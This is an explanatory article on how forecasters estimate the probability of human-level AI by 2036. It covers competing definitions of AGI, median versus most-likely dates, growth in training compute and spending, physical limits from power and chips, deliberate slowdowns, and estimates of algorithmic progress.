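# Estimating the probability of human-level AI within a decade: the inputs, the judgement that joins them, and why experts disagree

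## What is being forecast and what goes into the forecast

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Computer scientists have guessed when it will arrive since the 1950s, mostly from intuition. More recently, forecasters have begun to base their estimates on measurements of how much computing power developers use to train a model, what that power costs, how quickly training methods improve, and how models score on tests. They then give either a date or the probability that human-level AI will arrive within a given period, such as the ten years to the end of 2036.

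Turning measured quantities, such as spending figures or test scores, into a probability like "40% by 2036" requires someone to judge how much ability AI will gain from more computing power and how much it still lacks. Informed people judge this differently, and quite often they are also forecasting different things under the same name.

### Four definitions

Most forecasters write about "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a term whose meaning has shifted since it first appeared in technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The same month Shane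 Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped coin the term, said it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved. The institute he helps direct defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). All three men could look at the same models, so they may have disagreed about what counts as AGI rather than about what the models could do.

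Forecasts with numbers attached usually come with a written definition, and four of these recur.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work and excludes only tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents had to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

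The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists and skilled forecasters who answer regular questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives LEAP's definition of AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast whether and when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, rather than when the system will exist. A footnote to the same article instead defines AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which raises the human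 standard and drops the cost limit.

Legg prefers a scale that starts at "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Legg offered a practical test, under which a machine is AGI for all practical purposes if people make an effort to find a cognitive task at which it falls below human performance and cannot find one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, doubts that even the typical-human standard is close, and objects that it is a much lower bar than the one he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier.

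The fourth milestone, the "Automated Coder", is much narrower. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group, which forecasts AI progress, treats this as a stage on the way to "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

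| Milestone | Human standard | Work covered | Cost test | Condition or point of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers | Every task, physical ones included | Cheaper than people | Feasible; science continues undisrupted |
| LEAP's AGI | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | At most five times human cost | On sale; most panelists agree |
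| Minimal AGI | Typical person | Cognitive tasks most people do | None | Such an agent exists |
| Automated Coder | A leading company's own engineers | Software engineering | Left to the company's choice | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |

High-level machine intelligence is the hardest of the four to meet. A single trade that machines couldn't do, such as rewiring old houses, would delay it even if every office job had been automated. LEAP's version is a good deal easier because it excludes manual work and allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but it is still far harder than minimal AGI. Neither minimal AGI nor the Automated Coder is clearly harder than the other. A system might replace a company's programmers and still follow a film worse than an ordinary viewer does, or it might handle everyday mental tasks but write mediocre software. LEAP's definition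 comes closest to the ordinary idea of human-level AI, since it covers nearly all intellectual work and sets a professional standard.

Two analysts with identical forecasts can appear to disagree about when AGI will arrive because they define it differently. Suppose both expect AI to handle most people's everyday mental tasks by 2028, replace programmers at the leading companies by 2030, outdo strong professionals at nearly all desk work by 2034, and do the work of electricians and nurses for less money by 2050 (the dates are invented). The analyst using Legg's minimal definition would say AGI arrives in 2028, and the one using the researcher survey's definition would say 2050.

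Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others about every *occupation*, which they called "full automation of labor". In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast reached 50% more than sixty years later for occupations than for tasks, although occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume undisrupted science, and the question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought the difficulties to mind. A gap this large between such similar questions is a reason not to treat survey dates as accurate to the year, or even to the decade.

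Sharper wording also has a drawback. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) likens AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see it and plan for it, but once they are inside it they cannot agree on when they entered. Ord would rather forecast a loose threshold, such as AI capable of changing civilisation, than a crisp one, such as the replacement of 99% of remote jobs. He argues that a crisp threshold leaves the forecaster worrying about the last 1%, which may be jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons. One reader replied that people would argue for years about whether the world had crossed a loose threshold. Ord may well be right about planning a career, but the objection is stronger for a probability with a closing date, because nobody can score a forecast while people still dispute whether the event has happened.

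### A date and a probability

Even with a fixed definition of human-level AI, a forecaster can report the same beliefs as several different numbers. The *median* date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The *most likely year*, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability of arrival. The *probability within a window* is the sum of the probabilities for the years in that window. A forecaster whose median is the end of 2036 therefore gives a 50% probability to the decade ending then.

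These numbers can give different impressions of when a milestone will arrive, because beliefs about arrival rarely form a symmetrical bell curve. A milestone that has not yet arrived cannot arrive before today, but it can be delayed by decades, so the curve rises quickly to a peak and then trails off in a long tail to the right. The tail makes the median later than the peak. Ord notes that nearly all the experts' curves he collected have this shape.

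The log-normal, a standard curve of this kind, shows how far apart the numbers can be. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the median wait and a spread determine the whole curve. The true wait has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 2.7 of the median, in either direction, if the spread is wide, and within a factor of 1.35 if it is narrow. The table counts waits from the end of 2026.

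| Median | Spread | Most likely time | Probability by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2034 | Wide | Late 2029 | 59% |
| End of 2034 | Narrow | Early 2034 | 77% |
| End of 2041 | Wide | Mid-2032 | 34% |
| End of 2041 | Narrow | Late 2040 | 9% |

Two forecasters with the same median of 2041 can thus put the chance of reaching the milestone in the coming decade at 34% or at 9%, depending only on how sure they are of the date. In the first row, the most likely arrival date is five years before the median, and the forecaster sees only a 16% chance that the milestone will have arrived by that date.

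*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known case of confusion on this point. It told a detailed story in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, and many readers took it for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the writers added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Several newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay, though part of it was only the gap between a most likely year and a median.

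Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for the matching probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the median wait was twice as long in the fixed-years group. They could not tell which form is more accurate and gave the two equal weight. A question about "the probability by 2036" fixes the year, so it tends to produce forecasts of later arrival.

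A forecast also depends on the conditions it assumes. LEAP's panelists give a median year for AGI assuming it arrives before 2100, and separately estimate the probability that it does. If a panelist thought AGI had a 75% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 if it arrives before 2100 at all, the overall probability of AGI by 2036 would be 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect the same milestone later than the forecast date.

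### From money to a probability

The inputs to a forecast begin with money, which buys the chips, buildings and electricity needed for computation. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication. Kokotajlo and colleagues list 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and 2 × 10²⁵ for its successor GPT-4. Increases this large are easier to handle in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, because they can be added instead of multiplied. A tenfold rise followed by a hundredfold rise is one order of magnitude plus two, or three in total. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude.

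Developers use compute at three stages. In *pretraining*, a model works through a vast body of text and learns to predict the next piece of it. Its *loss* is its average error on text it has not seen, so lower loss means better prediction. The error on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word before seeing it. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and one eighth gives 2.08. In *reinforcement learning*, which follows, the model tries tasks such as writing a program, and training rewards the attempts that succeed. *Inference compute* is what the finished model uses each time it answers, including any reasoning it writes out first. LEAP's cost limit applies to this last stage.

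A forecast combines these pieces in sequence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that by 2036 developers spend ten times as much on their largest training run, and that a dollar buys four times as many operations. Training compute then rises 40-fold, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. Suppose also that better methods let each operation accomplish as much as 25 do today. Together, these gains raise what forecasters call effective compute 1,000-fold, or three orders of magnitude. Forecasters then use a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, to predict how much this increase will reduce loss.

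Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and nobody has an equation that converts it into the ability to run an audit or design an experiment. The forecaster has to judge what a model with three more orders of magnitude of compute could do, and how that compares with what human-level AI requires. Suppose she thinks there is a 15% chance that one more order of magnitude is enough, a 30% chance that two or fewer are, and a 45% chance that three or fewer are. The remaining 55% covers cases where more than three are needed, or where no amount of compute would be enough with current methods. If she expects growth of three orders by 2036, her probability for that year is 45%. If she gives even odds to growth of two orders or three, it drops to 37.5%, the average of 30% and 45%. A colleague who accepts all her figures for money, chips and methods, but sees only a 10% chance that three orders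 are enough, arrives at 10% for growth of three orders.

Forecasters disagree about how well test scores measure progress towards human-level AI. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, observes that a person can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting test scores to rise slowly, if they think the tests are a poor guide to what is missing. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away.

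The inputs are better established, though their relative importance is uncertain. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that the past decade had brought only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the price of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing prices would have reduced progress the most, and halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress the least. But the averages were fairly close together, and many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misread the question. The result is only weak evidence against forecasts that rely on cheaper computing alone.

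The real process is also less tidy than a chain. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can add ability without lowering the pretraining loss, and AI that helps its own developers can speed up several links at once. The AI Futures Project still uses effective compute in its model, but concedes that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, its forecasters extrapolate three trends: the length of the programming tasks AI can finish, how much AI speeds up human programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. For task length and revenue, they must then guess which value would mean that the milestone had arrived, though they doubt that any finite task length would.

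## How much computing power and money will go into training

Analysts track training compute more closely than any other input. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put growth in the compute used to train leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Ten more years at that pace would add seven orders of magnitude, but the money would run out first. A forecaster therefore has to judge how long this pace can last and how fast compute will grow afterwards.

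### The factors behind fivefold growth

Growth in training compute can be broken down by money or by hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a leading training run rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI measures directly. In hardware terms, training compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run.

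| Factor | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a leading run | 3.5× | Current trend |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69× | Since 2018 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | Since 2018 |
| Length of a run | 1.4× | Since 2020 |
| Share of a company's chips given to one run | No published trend | |

The figures for chip numbers and speed come from Epoch AI's separate study of models since 2018, which found total growth of 4.2-fold a year. Both splits describe the same runs, so a forecaster shouldn't add the effect of longer runs to that of higher spending, which already includes the cost of the extra weeks. Chip performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

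Run length is the factor closest to its limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. If a developer wants a finished model by a fixed date, starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and methods. If chips improve 1.35-fold a year and methods threefold, starting a year earlier divides what the run achieves per unit of time by 4.05. The total achieved by a run of *T* years is then proportional to *T* ÷ 4.05^*T*, which peaks when *T* is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 8.6 months. On current trends developers will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by spending more on chips.

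A company can also enlarge its biggest run by taking chips from other work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12.3% and 22.6% of theirs on final runs. Companies rarely disclose such figures, so there is no trend to extrapolate. In principle OpenAI could have made one run about ten times larger without renting more chips, but it could do so only once, and it would have given up the experiments that show how to train the model.

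A company's largest training run can also shrink while its stock of chips grows. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times more training compute for each numbered generation of its GPT models than for the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled in 2025, the year it released GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

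### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Most compute figures for recent models are outsiders' estimates, because AI companies usually keep the real numbers secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

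Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes and costs, pointed out in the same discussion that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He still halved his estimate of the hardware behind the Opus 4 models, from 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to about 25,000. For the larger model Anthropic plans to train next, he cut his guess from 6 × 10²⁷ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁷, though part of that drop comes from assuming more precise and more expensive arithmetic.

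If outsiders overestimated the computing power used to train recent models, they may also have overestimated how fast it grew. For example, if their estimates were right in 2020 but three times too high by 2026, apparent growth of fivefold a year would really have been 4.2-fold. The actual error in Epoch AI's trend is probably smaller, because the trend covers several companies and Anthropic may be unusual. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

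The disclosure also lowers the starting point for forecasts. A forecaster might think human-level AI needs 10³⁰ operations with current methods (an invented figure). If she had believed today's best models used 3 × 10²⁶, she would have calculated a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10²⁶ widens the gap to four orders, which delays her forecast by about eight months at a growth rate of 0.7 orders a year.

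But she also has reason to lower her estimate of the computing power required. What Kaplan wrote doesn't change how capable the models are, so each operation must have contributed more to their ability than she thought. This fits his view that better methods have driven most recent gains. If she lowers her estimate threefold, the delay disappears. A forecast that only extrapolates test scores over time doesn't change, because it never used the compute figure.

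Smaller runs also cost less, which leaves spending more room to grow. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with a short formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. The estimate uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With a utilisation of 25% and a price of $2 per chip-hour, both within its ranges, 10²⁶ operations take about 112 million chip-hours and cost roughly $225 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run that relies heavily on it would cost more.

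### Spending and its ceiling

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* projected that the "hyperscalers", the companies that build most of the largest data centres, would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to be investing more than their operations bring in. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders.

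The developers' own computing costs are rising even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's reached almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's costs have been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

Very little of this money pays for final training runs. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. If final runs still used a tenth of the rest, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of the total.

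Even so, the cost of a single run can't keep rising at its present rate for a decade. If a run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, a run would cost $243 billion after five years and $2.2 trillion after seven. Starting from $225 million instead would delay those costs by only 16 months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so a $2.2 trillion run would consume about 2%. If costs rose 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion, a run would pass $2 trillion in just over six years.

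The slowdown could start well before any single run costs a trillion dollars. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown the industry because they started small. At the end of 2025 they had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute between them. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20%, and if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry. Fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its investment in AI every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

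### Is the chance concentrated in the next few years?

If spending on the largest training run stopped growing, better chips would still increase its compute by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, about a quarter of today's pace. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so progress comparable to the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. Natural text for training would run out at about the same time. The essay concludes that if AI hasn't reached the crucial abilities by around 2030, it might take decades to do so.

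A simple calculation shows how this concentrates the probability. Suppose a forecaster gives each further tenfold increase in training compute a 10% chance of being the one that produces human-level AI, and ignores better methods. The 10% and the dates at which growth slows are invented. Growth starts from the end of 2026.

| Growth in training compute | Added by end of 2030 | Added by end of 2036 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2036 |
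|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold until 2028, then better chips only | 1.7 orders | 2.8 orders | 17% | 28% |
| Fivefold until 2030, then better chips only | 2.8 orders | 3.8 orders | 28% | 38% |
| Fivefold until 2030, then spending also grows 1.5-fold a year | 2.8 orders | 4.9 orders | 28% | 49% |

In the second row, the forecaster gives human-level AI a 7% chance of arriving in each year of fast growth and a 1.7% chance in each year after that. Nearly three quarters of the decade's probability falls in the first four years. If human-level AI has not arrived by 2031, someone who holds this view should therefore become more pessimistic about the years that follow.

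The main reply, shown in the third row, is that revenue could keep investment growing. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (the current rate projected over a full year) rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Lenders have responded. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Separate companies, rather than Anthropic, did most of this borrowing. They borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips and about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, and they will repay the loans from rent. For $30 billion of the chip debt, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover much of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest portion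 with that promise and 8.5% on a riskier portion without it.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the evidence supports that for sums in the tens of billions. The evidence is much weaker for trillions, a scale at which no supplier could credibly guarantee the debt. The argument is also partly circular, because revenue large enough to pay for trillion-dollar runs would probably come from AI that already does a good share of the world's paid work. Money is therefore most likely to sustain growth in training compute if human-level AI is already close, and least likely to do so if progress has disappointed.

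Cheaper chips are a weaker reply. Ten years of improvement at 1.49-fold a year would multiply the compute a dollar buys by 54, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, which developers now gain in about two and a half years. Even with level investment, though, companies would keep adding chips to those they already have, and researchers would keep finding better methods. The argument for concentration is strongest for a forecaster who thinks raw compute matters most.

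### Power, chips and data

Physical supply could end the fast growth before money does. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined four possible limits on fourfold yearly growth: electric power, chip production, training data and the "latency wall". The latency wall exists because the steps of a training run must happen in sequence and each takes some minimum time, so beyond some point extra chips don't make the run finish sooner. Epoch AI judged that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, or 2.6 orders of magnitude more. Its later report *AI in 2030* also found that the trends could continue to 2030, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's trends page still said that it expected them to continue until then.

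Power demand is rising as individual sites grow. The biggest data centres of late 2026 are only approaching one gigawatt, but Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. An Epoch AI paper, reported in April 2025 by PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need nine gigawatts in June 2030. The present pace would reach that level roughly a year early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would rise from one gigawatt to nine in about 32 months.

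The same paper concluded that developers could probably obtain the 2 million chips and $200 billion needed for such a machine, but might run short of electricity by 2030. When Epoch AI made its projection for single training runs, it estimated that all AI data centres in the United States had a combined power capacity of about 5 gigawatts. A training run at the top of its projected range would need about three times that.

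Shortages of memory and of packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its memory, limited the output of AI chips in 2025 more than the supply of processors did, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. These shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

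Construction times make the near future easier to predict than the rest of the decade. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites that will train the models of 2028 are mostly being built or planned already. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. In an earlier essay on construction delays, Epoch AI had expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, so at least one big project has moved faster than analysts had assumed.

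Data is the hardest of the four limits to put a date on. Developers can't increase the supply of human writing, but they can use compute to generate synthetic text, and some of the research budgets that Denain and Wu studied already went toward this. A shortage of text would therefore raise the cost of further training before it made training impossible. How much the shortage would reduce the gains from training depends on how well synthetic text replaces human writing.

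### Deliberate slowing

Companies and governments could also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He also proposed legislation to govern the pace of the most advanced AI, though he considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. At a growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a six-week delay reduces growth by 0.08 orders of magnitude, too little to affect a forecast for 2036.

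The kind of policy the AI Futures Project wants would matter far more. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that.

How much a slowdown changes a forecast depends on what it restricts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move chips from improving AI to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, the share of a company's compute used to improve AI falls from 66% to 20%. If the company's total compute kept quadrupling every year, the smaller share would provide as much compute as before within about ten months, so a single cut of that size would cause a delay of less than a year. A pause in training has a similar weakness if construction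 continues, because developers would resume with more and better chips than they had before. Only a limit that also slows the growth of compute, or tightens as compute grows, would cause a delay of years.

A forecaster can account for a possible slowdown by taking a weighted average. Suppose she thinks the probability of human-level AI by the end of 2036 is 50% if nobody slows development and 25% if governments enforce a long slowdown, and she gives the slowdown a 20% chance. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%, or 45%. If she doubled the chance of a slowdown, her overall probability would fall to 40%.

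## Better methods and the idea of effective compute

A developer that can't afford a larger training run can still get a better model by using its compute more efficiently. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*, a term that covers any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Effective compute combines these gains with raw compute:

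effective compute = C × A

C is training compute, and A is the gain in efficiency since a chosen base year. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ operations for its best model one year and 4 × 10²⁶ the next, while better methods let each operation achieve as much as six did before. Effective compute then rises by a factor of 4 × 6 = 24, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. With the first year's methods, the developer would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations to build the second model.

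Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers infer it from how well models perform. The estimates that Anson Ho collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. Ho's own best guess for all stages of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He says this guess might change from one day to the next.

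### How researchers estimate the gain

The simplest way to measure improvement in methods is to pick a level of performance and track how much compute it takes to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. This figure leaves out new abilities that older methods couldn't have matched with any realistic amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown thought these abilities probably accounted for more of the progress than the efficiency gains did.

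For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study led by Ho, added time to a scaling law. It drew on more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. An ordinary scaling law predicts loss from the size of the model, N, and the amount of text it trains on, D. In simplified form, the study's version lets both count for more each year:

loss = a ÷ (N × gᵗ)^α + b ÷ (D × hᵗ)^β

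Here *t* is the number of years since the base year, and the researchers chose the other six values to fit the data. They used *g* and *h* to calculate how much smaller a later training run could be and still reach the same loss. They found that the compute required halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 95% range is five to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Over the whole period, growth in compute contributed more than better methods did.

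The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year, which Ho now calls clearly false. He reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low, and that the true rate of growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Then they assumed that

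ability = k × ln(C) + b

where *k* is how much ability extra compute buys and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed models that differed only in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models met this condition, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much ability from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times as much compute. Methods therefore improved about sixfold a year.

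The result is fragile because it depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models from one company. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, using Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Tracking *b* through the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable models, also raises the central estimate to ninefold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It bases this on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a score with less compute than any before them. This is a reasonable way to measure how fast followers catch up, but the leaders probably improve more slowly. If the first model to reach a score wasted compute, every later one looks efficient by comparison. Followers can also learn from models that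 already exist. The first human-level AI would have no human-level predecessor to learn from, so the leaders' rate is more useful for forecasting it.

### Falling prices

Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a reasoning model from OpenAI could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

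This figure measures what customers pay to run a finished model, so it doesn't measure A, which concerns the compute a developer needs to train one. The two can move in opposite directions, because training a small model on far more text than usual makes training more expensive and each answer cheaper.

Prices also fall when chips improve or competitors accept lower profits. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until their rivals reach it. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, tried to remove these effects by studying only open models, which any company can offer, and adjusting for falling hardware prices. An overall decline of five- to tenfold a year shrank to about threefold. That is close to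 some estimates of A, but it still describes the efficiency of running models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying C by A assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by recreating past language models at small scale. They compared LSTMs, the networks that language researchers commonly used before 2017, with Transformers, the design behind today's chatbots.

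The researchers first replaced modern parts of a small Transformer with older equivalents, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern parts cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, all the changes since the LSTM made training 7.9 times as efficient, though multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, still left the total gain below 100-fold, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had implied 22,000-fold.

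They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The advantage grows in this way when the new design's scaling law has a larger exponent. Suppose the part of the loss that can be reduced falls in proportion to C^−p with the old design and C^−q with the new one. To match a new model trained with compute C, a developer using the old design needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so the gain, measured as the ratio of old compute to new, is proportional to C^(q/p − 1). If q is 30% larger than p, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

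Extending their curves to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

| Source of the gain | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7× | Yes |
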